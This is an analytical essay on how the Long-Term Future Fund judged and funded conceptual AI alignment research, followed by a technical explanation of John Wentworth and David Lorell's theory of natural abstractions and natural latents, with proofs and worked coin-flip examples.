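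Strohl named the observation method naturalism, after nineteenth-century naturalists, and meant it for subjects in which a person's existing concepts mislead them. Habryka saw it as a descendant of Focusing, the psychologist Eugene Gendlin's technique for putting a vague feeling into words, which alignment researchers had often described to him as one of their most useful mental tools. He liked Strohl's plan to work closely with a few researchers on problems they already had, since he found theories about how people ought to think mostly impossible to use. He thought there was a high probability that the project would produce little, but some chance that it would help many future researchers in a way few other projects could.

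This is a good argument for wanting a method, but it gives little reason to think that Strohl had one. Only the first post of a planned series existed. The other evidence was Habryka's good impression of Strohl and very positive references from former colleagues and early participants. People may leave a course like this feeling less stuck without being any closer to solving their problem, and readers can't tell from a testimonial which has happened. The argument also casts doubt on the rest of the fund's spending on theory. If new researchers couldn't find useful work because they lacked a method, paying more of them to look for such work would do little good until somebody supplied one.

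### Taking other people's word for it

Habryka deferred to others even more with Kosoy than he had with Turner. Her theory was technically dense, and he hadn't found anyone else who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. In 2023 he had a decent number of positive references for her, and her comments in other discussions suggested to him that she understood alignment pretty deeply. He guessed that her research would expose confusions and mistaken assumptions in how people expect machine intelligence to work, and that resolving these would help researchers choose among possible approaches. He added that he didn't particularly trust this guess, since he was "substantially deferring to other people".

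A manager with a few hours a week can't master learning theory for one application, so it was sensible to defer to referees. The value of their references depends on whether they formed their opinions independently. Suppose a manager gives an applicant a 10% chance of doing valuable research, and good researchers are three times as likely as poor ones to get a warm reference. Three independent warm references would raise the chance to 75%. If all three referees had formed their view in the same conversation, their references would count as one and raise it only to 25%.

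Wentworth's references came largely from MIRI. Habryka explained the first grant, in 2019, by saying that Wentworth had attended a MIRI summer programme and proposed research directions there that excited MIRI's researchers. Several alignment researchers had also given him strong testimonials. Daniel Demski, whose grant appears in the same report, had attended MIRI's summer programme twice and had testimonials from people he worked with there. Hubinger, who assessed Wentworth's 2021 application, made the outside-view case by noting that he, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, all MIRI researchers, thought highly of Wentworth.

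Hubinger's defence was that MIRI researchers are a good group to ask about agent foundations. That is reasonable, because independent opinions from people who can't follow the mathematics would be of little use. But while MIRI's researchers could tell the fund whether Wentworth was good at the kind of work they valued, they were less well placed to judge whether that kind of work would ever matter, because they had already committed their own careers to it. Turner's references are a little more persuasive on that question, because Habryka had talked to sceptics as well as admirers and was a sceptic himself.

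One manager had something like a policy of deferring to other researchers. In the 2020 question session, this manager was willing to fund any safety research that a sufficiently large group of smart researchers would find promising. The same manager would have been unlikely to fund speculative work on other routes to advanced AI if it were certain that such AI was coming soon and would consist of large neural networks. Relying on references could also count against applicants. Asya Bergal's list of common reasons for rejection included applicants who had no track record and nobody whose judgement she trusted to vouch for them.

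In 2020 the fund had no system for checking whose praise turned out to be right. Habryka said the managers had never made formal forecasts about grants because it took too long to get five "relatively disagreeable people" to agree on what to measure. At LessWrong, he had needed at least five to ten hours to write a useful set of forecasts. The managers did sometimes note informally what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea. Gleave wanted to review the grants on which their scores had differed most, to learn whether the fund should trust one enthusiast or wait for a consensus. The fund also added expertise by bringing in Gleave and Bergal in September 2020, which it said at the time would help it evaluate work on AI safety and strategy more carefully.

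### Working alone

Gleave held independent researchers to a higher standard. Linda Linsefors, who was working on ways to support independent researchers, challenged him on this in the December 2020 discussion. She pointed out that safety organisations had so few entry-level jobs that failing to get one was weak evidence about a person's ability. Bergal agreed, and gave this as one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave agreed that competition for jobs was strong, but saw the grants as temporary support for people who would be ready for a job in a few years. He thought the structure and mentoring of an organisation had huge advantages, and would rather help organisations grow faster than have a large fraction of researchers stay independent.

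Linsefors replied that the founders of safety organisations had managed without mentors in AI safety, and described an organisation as "just a crystalized collaboration of previously independent researchers". Her examples show that researchers can succeed without such mentors, but not how often, since anyone who worked alone and failed would not have founded an organisation. Gleave said he would become more enthusiastic if flourishing communities formed among independent researchers, and he credited LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical work, with helping.

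Gleave supported Adam Shimi's application to spend a year working on goal-directedness, although he doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a definition that everybody accepted. He thought loose language was causing a lot of confusion and expected the attempts to expose hidden assumptions. He also admired Shimi's review of the existing literature and thought the field could use more such summaries. Shimi's doctorate in the theory of distributed computing suggested that he could make progress without much supervision, and Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week. Shimi eventually wanted a job at an organisation, but the pandemic had made one hard to find.

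Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's papers on distributed computing had only six citations between them. He didn't know the subject well enough to judge the papers, so he relied mostly on his impression of Shimi's newer writing about AI. The grant was still much more conventional than Kosoy's, because Gleave liked the topic, had read the work, knew who would be checking on it, and expected Shimi to get a job.

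Daniel Eth, another guest manager, described the dangers of long-term independent research when he assessed Tegan McCaslin, who studied AI forecasting and was about to receive her third grant. He thought the worst danger was that a researcher could lose touch with what the field needs and produce almost nothing of value. People who work alone also get little feedback on their projects or skills. Their good work may go unnoticed too, because no organisation passes it on to people who could use it. Eth thought McCaslin had kept in touch with the field but hadn't received the attention she deserved. He advised her to post more unfinished work where others could comment on it.

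All these dangers are worse in conceptual alignment research. Forecasters broadly agree on what they want to know, so Eth could say that McCaslin hadn't drifted from the field's concerns. Agent foundations researchers have no such agreement, so a theorist who has drifted into irrelevant mathematics can look much like one who is ahead of everyone else. Posting drafts helps only if somebody can criticise them. Habryka had trouble finding anyone to explain Kosoy's theory, which suggests that few people could have told her if it was going wrong. Turner explained his work far better and had many more readers, but some of them overestimated what he had proved.

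### Forum posts as a filter

Applicants could impress the fund through public writing without knowing anyone. In 2019 Habryka said one of the main reasons for Wentworth's first grant was that he posted often on the Alignment Forum and drew serious responses from leading researchers. Habryka also wrote that he probably wouldn't have recommended Manheim's grant if Manheim hadn't shared his thinking openly online.

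Readers of the August 2019 payout report had pushed for this. One commenter said that most of the independent safety researchers funded in the previous two rounds had little or no online presence, and listed five people who wrote well about alignment on LessWrong as better candidates. A manager replied that the fund would gladly have supported more people like these, but few had applied, and that some grantees had come through Alex Zhu's personal networking. The commenter's list included Wentworth, who received his first grant in the next report, and Hubinger, who was assessing Wentworth's application for the fund less than two years later.

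Anyone can read and criticise a forum post, which makes it fairer evidence than a private recommendation. Relying on posts still favours people who write quickly and enjoy arguing in public. Another commenter in the thread replied that most alignment researchers hardly posted, and that the people at private research retreats were better on average. One of the five said that they wrote slowly, had been rejected after a half-hearted application, and had no references because they knew few researchers. Someone in that position had almost no way to get noticed except by posting.

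The forum was also less independent of the references than it looked. A commenter noted that even the Alignment Forum leaned towards the kind of work MIRI did and away from research at universities and AI companies. Habryka helped to run LessWrong, and another participant expected him to favour people who were active there. So when MIRI researchers recommended Wentworth, the popularity of his posts on the Alignment Forum was only partly a separate reason to fund him.

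### Judging friends and colleagues

The field was small, so managers often knew the applicants. In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka (2020) published a draft conflict-of-interest policy and told donors to expect a significant fraction of grants to go to people or organisations the managers had a past relationship with. Managers would have to withdraw from decisions about close relatives, current partners, and partners from the past year. They would only have to disclose close friendships with applicants and substantial projects they had worked on together. The draft's suggested threshold for a substantial project was at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work.

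Will Bradshaw, a commenter, thought this too lax and wanted managers to withdraw from decisions about close friends and active collaborators. Ozzie Gooen, later a guest manager, suggested that one person could deal with an applicant while another made the decision. He added that applicants might feel more at ease if their friends weren't judging them. Jonas Vollmer, who was running EA Funds by the end of that year, saw little downside to withdrawing, because a conflicted manager could still tell the others what they knew.

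Habryka answered that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to assess it, and these were the ones most likely to have ties to the applicant. In his experience, managers who recused themselves also stopped arguing for the grant, and a part-time committee didn't have time to learn what they knew. The fund would then miss its best opportunities, and managers would have a reason to avoid getting to know promising people. He preferred that managers put extra work into such grants, veto the ones that seemed to result from a conflict of interest, and tell the public about the rest. In the public summary of its policy, Open Philanthropy likewise describes close ties to grantees' communities as a source of useful context.

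A commenter, Larks, thought the comparison with Open Philanthropy was misleading because that foundation mainly advised a few wealthy people who could ask it anything, whereas the fund's donors had only the information it published, like shareholders in a listed company. Habryka replied that he wanted to copy Open Philanthropy's reluctance to exclude managers, but not its reluctance to disclose. Zhu had already disclosed in April 2019 that he and one of his grantees, Anand Srinivasan, had founded a company together.

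By 2021 the managers were stricter about conflicts of interest than the draft required. Hubinger stayed out of the final discussion and vote on Shimi, whom he was mentoring, although the draft would have let him vote if he disclosed the collaboration. Eth and Gooen stayed out of the decision on Manheim's project, which Eth helped to lead. Both grants were approved, so an application could succeed even after a manager withdrew. But the payout reports list only successful applications, so they would omit any that failed because their best advocate had withdrawn.

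A later working version of the policy made withdrawal the default for managers with a conflict of interest. They were to leave both the discussion and the shared assessment document so that their colleagues could speak freely, though colleagues could still ask them for information. If nobody else could judge an application properly, and no other good funder could take it, the fund preferred an assessment from a manager with a conflict to none. Managers no longer had to mention conflicts or withdrawals in the payout reports, so donors could not conclude from the lack of a note beside a grant that nobody had a conflict.

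## How long the fund was prepared to wait for results

When the public questioned the LTFF's managers in 2020 and 2023, none of them named a number of years within which research had to pay off. Bergal didn't name one in *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*, and neither did her colleagues in their 2023 post on marginal grants. When the payout reports give a period for a conceptual grant, it is usually the length of the stipend, which ranges from three months for Matt MacDermott to three years for Richard Ngo. A stipend's length only shows when the money will run out. A theory of agency could easily take several stipends to finish, and longer still to help anyone who builds AI.

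The managers discussed how soon they expected advanced AI, which limits how long anyone can wait for results. Their answers suggest they were quite patient, though partly because they didn't think the exact date mattered much to their decisions.

### What the managers expected

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Ask Us Anything!* (2020), one manager, an AI researcher, estimated about a 40% chance that the first transformative AI would come from a company that was very young or didn't exist yet, but perhaps 20% if such AI arrived within twenty years. The manager attributed the difference partly to "not expecting transformative AI particularly soon". The two estimates are consistent only if the manager saw at least a 25% chance that transformative AI would take more than twenty years, and probably a good deal more. Another manager expected this century to be extremely influential but thought there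 would be important work to do at many points in it. Managers with these views had little reason to reject a project because it might take ten years.

By September 2023 donors were pressing the managers harder. At that month's session (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023), Greg Colbourn, a commenter, asked when each manager expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. Daniel Eth, by then a guest manager again, gave a median of about 15 years, with high uncertainty, and said the date by which AGI had a 10% chance of arriving was less than ten years away. Colbourn asked him to keep the earlier date in mind when making grants. Eth replied that changes in these estimates were "unlikely to be cruxy", meaning that they probably wouldn't change a decision. He added that knowing for certain that AGI would arrive in a particular year of the 2020s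 would matter, but that moving the 10% date by a few years mattered less.

Colbourn thought it mattered enormously if the 10% date was 2023 or 2024. He thought there was no longer enough time to count on alignment research, and that funders should put most of their money into winning a global moratorium on AGI. When Zhang asked which grants the fund had got wrong, Colbourn said he didn't know who had applied, and listed organisations he thought the fund should support, several of which were campaigning for a pause.

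Two other managers discussed this idea in Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, the thread for the same session. A new manager, who had left technical alignment for governance, was keen to fund work that would buy time for alignment research, but said the fund depended on who applied. The other was unsure whether campaigns to buy time did more good than harm, because computing power could build up during a pause and AI might then advance very suddenly when it ended. The fund therefore had no agreed policy of buying time to go with the slow research it supported.

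For many grants, the managers were betting on a career, which takes longer to produce results than any single project. Bergal said in 2020 that if a newcomer to AI safety turned out to be good, she had in some sense paid for "a whole lifetime of high-quality AI safety research". In 2023 a manager calculated that supporting a typical alignment researcher forever, at about $100,000 a year, is equivalent to a single payment of $1 million today, using a 10% discount rate. About half of that million pays for work more than seven years away. The manager acknowledged ignoring the possibility that AI would end the researcher's career. With a 20% chance of that every year, the same calculation would come to roughly $270,000.

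### The price of a ten-year wait

Short timelines can greatly reduce the value of slow research. Suppose a project will be useful in ten years, but worthless if transformative AI arrives first. If the yearly chance of that is 5%, the project keeps about 60% of the value it would otherwise have (0.95^10). If the yearly chance is 20%, it keeps only about 11%.

A project that pays off in two years keeps 90% of its value at the 5% rate and 64% at the 20% rate. To be the better choice, the ten-year project therefore has to be about one and a half times as valuable as the two-year project at 5%, and about six times as valuable at 20%. Agent foundations might fairly easily be one and a half times as valuable, but six times is much harder to reach, particularly since most theoretical projects will probably fail for reasons unrelated to timing.

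Eth's answer looks reasonable in this light. If the yearly chance is constant, a median of 15 years means that research that takes ten years to produce results keeps 63% of its value. A median of 12 years lowers this to 56%, which hardly matters to a committee that scores projects on rough impressions, but a median of five years would lower it to 25%. A manager could therefore ignore small changes in timelines, but had to notice when several in the same direction added up to a large one.

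Uncertainty about timelines helps the case for slow research. Suppose a manager thinks the yearly chance of AI arriving is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. Ten-year research keeps 60% of its value in the first case and 11% in the second, which averages to 35%. Using the average yearly chance, 12.5%, would wrongly give 26%. Most of the 35% comes from the case where AI is slow to arrive, so the manager should judge the project mainly by how useful it would be then.

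In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT (2023) argued for this sort of spread. He didn't think AGI was very likely to come very soon, and wanted people to work on things that would help if it came in 20 or 50 years as well as things that would help within ten. He thanked Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the fund's 2019 grantees, and Alex Zhu, a former manager, for related conversations.

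If AGI is 50 years away, work that a large team could finish quickly can reasonably wait until the field has more people and money. The case for delaying theory is weaker, because researchers often can't start one step until they have finished the one before. For example, they can't measure goals in a neural network until they have defined what they are measuring, and hiring more people wouldn't let them skip that step.

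The ten-year figure may also be too pessimistic, because research can be useful before it is complete. Habryka hoped for this kind of early benefit from Kosoy's work, and Gleave hoped for it from Shimi's. For example, a safety researcher could drop a bad experiment a week after reading a good paper on why the usual definition of a goal applies even to a brick.

But this can only happen if other researchers understand the work, and Kosoy's theory was already hard for them to understand. Habryka also said in 2023 that grants meant to help people think and reason better were among the most controversial with his colleagues. Eth noticed more disagreement about grants that would have an effect only indirectly. Clearer thinking may be the quickest benefit of conceptual work, but it's also one of the hardest to check.

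By November 2024 the grants near the Long-Term Future Fund's threshold were mostly short. The fund published nine fictionalised examples based on recent applications. Seven had a stated length of a year or less, and none was in agent foundations. One was for three people to spend three months building a test of goal-directed behaviour in language models. They could produce scores much sooner than Shimi could settle what goal-directedness means, but they would still have to choose a definition to know what the scores measured.

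### Whether AI can shorten the wait

In 2023, one fund manager thought AI might make it easier to turn money into useful labour, and another mentioned that this might happen for research by 2028. By 2026 AI systems were proving open problems in mathematics, including some famous ones. If a theorist's remaining work is mostly proofs, a ten-year project could become much shorter.

The benefit depends on how much of the work is proving things. In the pessimistic case above, where AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a ten-year project keeps 11% of its value. If three of those years would go on proofs and a machine did all the proofs instantly, the project would take seven years and keep 21%. If seven of the years would go on proofs, it would take three years and keep 51%.

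Some of the fund's grantees had problems that a machine prover could work on directly. Once Daniel Demski had written down his axioms for rational choice and the conclusion he wanted, a prover could try removing each axiom in turn. Anand Srinivasan's project on what AI systems can represent would benefit less. Before a machine can prove that a program can't represent a plan to take over, someone has to define such a plan mathematically. A definition that leaves out the dangerous plans would make the theorem easier to prove but useless.

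Conceptual researchers spend much of their effort on definitions, so finding good ones is probably a more serious bottleneck than proving theorems. Fast provers would still help. A theorist could propose a definition of having a goal and learn within hours, instead of months, that it also covers a marble rolling into a bowl. The theorist would then have to decide whether the marble counts against the definition, and a proof checker can't make that decision. AI systems may become good at this kind of judgement too, but success in proving theorems that people have already stated is only weak evidence that they will.

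The same progress also brings the deadline closer. Suppose AI assistance cuts a project from ten years to seven, but the advances behind it raise the yearly chance of transformative AI from 5% to 10%. The project then keeps 48% of its value, compared with 60% before. AI assistance also weakens the case for paying people to prove theorems now, since a result that takes a year today may take an afternoon in 2030. Paying people to find the right questions looks better, at least until AI can do that too.

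### Paying for a long project in short stages

The LTFF could support a ten-year project without promising ten years of funding. It approved four grants to Wentworth over a little more than four years, and could have refused him each time. The two largest each covered only one year. Kosoy's two grants were further apart, and the second covered two years.

In 2020 the managers said they were happy to renew a grant if the person was making strong progress and independent work was still their best option. Every grantee had to report how they had spent the money, and applicants for renewal also faced a detailed evaluation of their earlier work. The managers didn't expect to renew most grants, since many were for one-off projects or for people changing careers. One questioner worried that grantees would go back to safer work when their money ran out, a worry Habryka shared. He liked the idea of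 the fund becoming more like a venture investor, which pays for the risky early stage and leaves later funding to others. This could work for a new organisation with a product or staff, but independent theorists had few other funders to move on to, although MIRI also funded Kosoy.

Short grants can save a lot of money on projects that fail. Suppose a project needs $100,000 a year for ten years, and a yearly review catches a hopeless project half the time. The fund would spend about $200,000 on an average hopeless project instead of $1 million. But if each review also had a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a good project, only 39% of good projects would survive all nine reviews. Frequent reviews are therefore much better for projects whose progress is easy to see. The sort of tenure Hubinger argued for would reduce the number of good projects stopped by mistake, but the fund would spend more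 on people who are no longer making progress.

At a renewal review, a fund manager can establish whether a theorist is still working, whether the proofs are correct, and whether other people are using the ideas. The manager may also learn that the theorist has dropped the original question, which may be a good or bad sign. It is much harder to tell whether a correct theorem will matter in eight years. In 2023 a commenter asked the managers about metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress. One manager found the subject interesting but was confused about how anyone could tell whether a person was making substantive progress on it. The commenter could only suggest using one's own judgement or trusting someone else's. A manager reviewing agent foundations work can also check proofs, but has much the same difficulty deciding whether they answer an important question.

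A project is easier to review when it ends with an experiment. Zhang and colleagues described a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer for computing time to test whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones. Clymer and his co-authors found that the models didn't naturally do so, and published the test for others to use. Even with experiments, reviewers can disagree about how valuable a result is. Zhang praised independent research on sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into parts that are easier for people to read. A senior safety researcher strongly objected that similar work by the AI company Anthropic was much more valuable, and Zhang said he lacked the technical expertise to settle the disagreement.

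The managers could also be lenient when they saw a problem. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had released none in the year before one of his grant renewals. The fund still approved $121,575 because his earlier videos had been unusually successful and he was asking for a fairly low stipend. A theorist with a strong record might have hoped for similar patience after a year with little output, but could not have used viewing figures to show that earlier work had succeeded.

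A participant in the 2020 session suggested that managers forecast how excited a trusted person would be about a grant twelve months later. This would have been quick and would have shown whether the managers were good at predicting the opinions of people they respected. For research with a ten-year horizon, though, it would mostly have tested whether the work still looked promising to people who liked that sort of work.

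The reviewers also changed. Hubinger wrote the case for Wentworth's 2021 grant but was no longer a manager in January 2024, when the fund approved Wentworth's largest grant. Habryka stayed much longer and could compare Turner's and Kosoy's later work with what he had expected at the start. A new manager would have found this comparison much harder because there were few written forecasts.

### When the threshold rose

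A researcher who depends on renewals also needs the fund to have money when each stipend ends. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund said it evened out its spending over months but generally not over years. If donations were unexpectedly high, it would seek more applications and lower the score needed for a grant, and if they were low it would raise the score. Among other reasons, the managers said that they weren't experts on when to spend and that donors had disliked slow payments in the past. The policy made sense for a fund that paid for many small projects, but someone halfway through a ten-year project could lose support because donations were low that year.

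The required score had fallen to 2.0 by 2022. It rose to 2.5 in November of that year, when money for long-term causes became scarcer, and had reached 2.9 by August 2023. It peaked around September and then returned to about its early-2023 level. Bergal calculated that the first increase would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022. The share of money excluded could have been higher or lower. The estimate also depends on managers having scored consistently, but they scored less carefully when an application was clearly above the threshold. A project that got 2.4 when it needed 2.0 might have received a different score if it had needed 2.5.

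Neither Bergal nor her colleagues published a breakdown by type of research. The only fictional grant for agent foundations in the August 2023 post was $85,000 for a computer science graduate to move into the field, and the fund would have made it only at the old threshold of 2.0. But the applicant had little to show for an earlier grant to study machine learning safety, which could explain the low score regardless of field.

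The grants suggest that the first increase in the funding threshold did not much reduce support for conceptual work. The fund made seven conceptual grants in the first ten months of 2022 and ten in the six months from November, though it may have decided some of the November grants under the old threshold. The average grant fell from about $79,000 to $35,000, so spending per month barely changed. The managers had apparently found theorists who would work for less, or persuaded theorists to accept shorter grants.

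Between May 2023 and March 2024, monthly spending on conceptual work was 45% lower than in the previous sixteen months, while the fund's total monthly spending was 36% lower. Conceptual work lost ground even though the managers had decided in 2023 to put nearly all their scarce money into alignment, which should have protected theorists from competition with fields such as biosecurity. Wentworth's $200,000 made up more than half of the conceptual total. Excluding his grants in both periods, the conceptual share fell from 6% to less than 3%. These figures could change a lot with a few different decisions, and they don't show how many theorists applied. Still, they suggest that by 2024 the fund was mainly willing to wait for a theorist it had already backed for years.

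## John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions

All four of John Wentworth's LTFF grants funded his study of abstraction, the way a mind replaces a system's detail with a short summary. A full water bottle contains more than 10²⁴ molecules, but six numbers describe where it is and which way it points, and a few more describe the lid. Wentworth wanted to know whether a very different mind would arrive at the same few numbers. If it would, engineers could hope to find human concepts inside an AI system. By 2026 he and his collaborator David Lorell had precisely defined a kind of summary that two minds are guaranteed to share under certain assumptions, and had a short theorem to justify the definition. They hadn't proved that real minds form such summaries.

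### Information that survives at a distance

Wentworth traced his interest in abstraction to bacteria in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on AXRP, a podcast that the Long-Term Future Fund had supported with $5,280 in 2021. *E. coli* finds sugar by comparing the current concentration with the concentration a moment earlier. The cell keeps swimming if the level is rising. If the level is falling, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as an organism gathering information and pursuing a goal, but their models are equations for chemical reactions, and nobody has a procedure for deriving the goal from the equations. Wentworth saw the same gap in financial markets and neural networks. He came to think that abstraction was the bottleneck because physics contains no boundary between an agent and its surroundings, so even treating the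 cell and the water as separate things is a way of summarising.

According to the list that Habryka published, the 2019 grant was for building such a theory "using real-world systems for a tight feedback loop". *Abstraction 2020*, a series of 26 posts that credits the grant, includes one called "Abstraction = Information at a Distance", a title that is close to the definition. For example, the rest of a gearbox responds to how fast a gear is turning but hardly at all to the vibration of a particular atom in one of its teeth, so a summary of the gear should include its speed and leave out the vibration.

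Most information fades as it travels. In the game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line, and the last one announces something quite different. Suppose the message is a yes or no, and each of 100 whispers has a 1% chance of reversing it. The last player will be right only about 57% of the time and will have 0.013 bits of information about the original, where one bit is the answer to a question for which yes and no are equally likely. If the players also pass along a written card, its text arrives intact.

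Wentworth's telephone theorem, which he published in August 2021, generalises this. It applies to a system *S* enclosed in a series of nested layers, where anything inside a layer can affect the outside only through that layer. Information about *S* reaches each layer only through the one before, so the amount can't rise from one layer to the next. Because it also can't fall below zero, it must level off. Far enough out, whatever information remains therefore passes from each layer to the next almost perfectly.

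For a gas in a sealed container, the layers can be successive moments. Collisions magnify the slightest error in measuring a molecule's position, so the measurement soon becomes useless for prediction, while the total energy and the number of molecules persist. Physicists also use these quantities to summarise a gas. The surviving information can be very small. In an example from Wentworth's talk slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, distant variables varied together in separate patterns, the first nearly 5,000 times as strong as the second and about three million times as strong as the third.

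The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so it doesn't specify how much information survives at a particular distance. The result also depends on how one draws the layers. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Layers drawn along the first beam preserve the cartoon, and layers drawn along the second preserve the heart rates. Wentworth agreed that each direction could give its own abstractions, and mentioned newer theorems that didn't need layers.

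Wentworth told Filan that the natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts: many kinds of mind that evolution or training produces in this world will converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones people use, and they mostly consist of information that stays relevant at a distance. His theorems dealt with the last part. They described the world, and he said they didn't yet address which minds would converge.

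One of his arguments for convergence drew on how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 black-and-white pictures with a million pixels, and so 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into apples and non-apples. A child who thought every sorting equally likely would need to see about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures to learn the word "apple". Children need only one or two, so they must have strong expectations about what a word could mean before they hear it. This is good evidence that people share a stock of candidate concepts, but weaker evidence about machines, because children have similar brains as well as living in the same world.

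### Two conditions on a summary

In December 2023, Wentworth and Lorell replaced the endless layers with two parts of the world. They had worked out the new framework over the previous year, and in *Natural Latents: The Math* they said that it handled approximation well, unlike their earlier results. They later tightened the definitions, and the version below follows *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, September 2025).

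A latent variable is a quantity that appears in somebody's model but not directly in the observations, such as the bias of a coin. Let *X* and *Y* be two parts of the world that a mind observes, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ satisfies **mediation** if it accounts for all the dependence between the parts:

P(*x*, *y* | λ) = P(*x* | λ) · P(*y* | λ) for all values *x*, *y* and λ.

To someone who knows Λ, then, *X* gives no further help in predicting *Y*. Λ satisfies **redundancy** if either part alone is enough to reveal it, meaning that there are functions *f* and *g* for which

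Λ = *f*(*X*) = *g*(*Y*) with probability 1.

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Mediation requires Λ to contain enough information, and redundancy stops it from containing too much. For two well-separated chunks of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, the temperature very nearly satisfies both conditions, because it can be measured from either chunk and the chunks have almost nothing else in common. Adding the position of one molecule in the first chunk would break redundancy. Replacing the temperature with only whether it is above 50 °C would break mediation, because two chunks that are both above 50 °C would still tend to be equally hot.

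Real cases only come close, so Wentworth and Lorell attach an error to each condition. Write H(*A* | *B*) for the average uncertainty about *A*, in bits, that remains after someone learns *B*. Write I(*A*; *B* | *C*) for the average amount by which learning *B* reduces uncertainty about *A* for someone who already knows *C*. The approximate conditions are

I(*X*; *Y* | Λ) ≤ ε_med,

H(Λ | *X*) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | *Y*) ≤ ε_red.

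Setting both errors to zero gives back the exact definitions. Wentworth and Lorell write the mediation error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost by using one probability distribution in place of another. With two parts, this gives the same number as before.

### Why the mediator determines the rest

The core theorem concerns two variables, *M* and *R*, that may come from different models. If *M* mediates between *X* and *Y*, and *R* is redundant, meaning that *R* = *f*(*X*) = *g*(*Y*), then *M* determines *R*. Wentworth and Lorell compare *M* to a pipe between *X* and *Y*. A fact that appears at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so anyone who inspects the pipe can find it.

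The exact version has a short proof when the variables are discrete, like coin flips. Given *M* = *m*, for any value *m* that *M* can take, the parts *X* and *Y* are independent. So *f*(*X*) and *g*(*Y*) are also independent, since each depends on only one part. But *f*(*X*) and *g*(*Y*) both equal *R*.

Choose any value *r*, and let *p* be the probability that *R* = *r* given *M* = *m*. Given *M* = *m*, the chance that *f*(*X*) and *g*(*Y*) both equal *r* is *p*, because they always agree. It is also *p* × *p*, because they are independent. So *p* = *p*², which is true only if *p* is 0 or 1. The probabilities of all the possible values of *R* add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1. Each value of *M* therefore fixes the value of *R*, which proves the theorem.

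When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about *R* that remains after learning *M* has a simple limit:

H(*R* | *M*) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an algebraic proof, and the argument can be put as follows. Split the remaining uncertainty into the part that *X* would remove and the part that it wouldn't:

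H(*R* | *M*) = I(*R*; *X* | *M*) + H(*R* | *M*, *X*).

The last term is at most ε_red because *X* alone nearly determines *R*. The other term is at most the information that *X* shares with *R* and *Y* together, given *M*. This equals what *X* shares with *Y*, which is at most ε_med, plus what *X* adds about *R* once *Y* is known, which is at most ε_red because *Y* alone nearly determines *R*. The three bounds sum to ε_med + 2ε_red.

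A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so the theorem applies to it in either role. It is a function of every mediator, so no mediator contains less information, and it determines every redundant variable, so no redundant variable contains more. If *X* and *Y* have two natural latents, each determines the other, so the two differ only in how their values are labeled.

### Two hundred flips of a coin

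Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random and flips it 200 times. One coin lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Let *X* be the first 100 flips and *Y* the last 100. The coin's bias mediates exactly between *X* and *Y*, because someone who knows the bias can't predict *Y* any better by looking at *X*.

The bias is also redundant, very nearly. The 80% coin gives about 80 heads in a batch, with a standard deviation of 4, so a result of 50 or fewer would be at least 7.5 standard deviations below the average. An observer who guesses the coin from the majority in one batch will be wrong about once in 75 billion attempts. The redundancy error depends heavily on the size of the batch:

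| Flips in each batch | Average uncertainty about the bias after seeing one batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits |
| 10 | 0.065 bits |
| 100 | 0.00000000005 bits |

A batch of 100 flips contains about 73 bits of information and shares only one bit, the natural latent, with the other batch.

A second observer might have no concept of bias and just remember the number of heads in the first batch. That number is also an exact mediator, since the order of the heads gives no information about which coin it is. By the theorem, the number must determine the bias to within 0 + 2 × 0.00000000005 bits, and the actual uncertainty is half this limit. By remembering the number, the second observer has therefore also stored the first observer's concept.

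The total number of heads in both batches fails badly as a natural latent, though it looks like a similar summary. If the total is 160 and the first batch had 79 heads, the second must have had 81. The batches are therefore strongly dependent given the total, with a mediation error of about 3.5 bits, and neither batch alone reveals the total. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about rolls of a die in *Natural Latents: The Math*, and warn that the subtlest mistakes with natural latents tend to come from this sort of excess precision.

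With only one flip in each batch, there is no useful natural latent. The bias still mediates between the two flips, but a single flip leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it. A constant would be perfectly redundant but would explain none of the 0.096 bits of information that the two flips share.

The two-coin case is unusually clean because the biases are far apart. Wentworth and Lorell's example uses a coin that could have any bias from 0 to 1 with equal probability. They ask whether two batches of 1,000 flips will agree on which side came up more often. The average uncertainty is 0.058 bits, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. This makes the theorem's limit about 0.12 bits, although tracking the two redundancy errors separately would halve it.

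*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes how someone who has never heard of the coins could still look for the latent. They draw a new first batch from predictions based on the old second batch, and a new second batch from predictions based on the old first batch. The new batches are unlikely to repeat the old ones exactly, but they almost certainly come from the same bias. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes looking for a variable that contains little information but shares as much as possible with each part separately, which may be an easier calculation. The bias contains one bit and shares all of it with each batch, for a total of 2. The first flip also contains one bit, but its total is only 1.28 because it is a poor clue to the second batch.

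### What two minds would have to agree on

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the problem that two theories can predict the same observations while describing completely different hidden causes. Wentworth and Lorell study when a mind can be sure of avoiding this problem. In their set-up, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X* and *Y*, and each has latent variables that account for all the dependence between *X* and *Y*. Alice wants a concept that is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's concepts, whatever they are.

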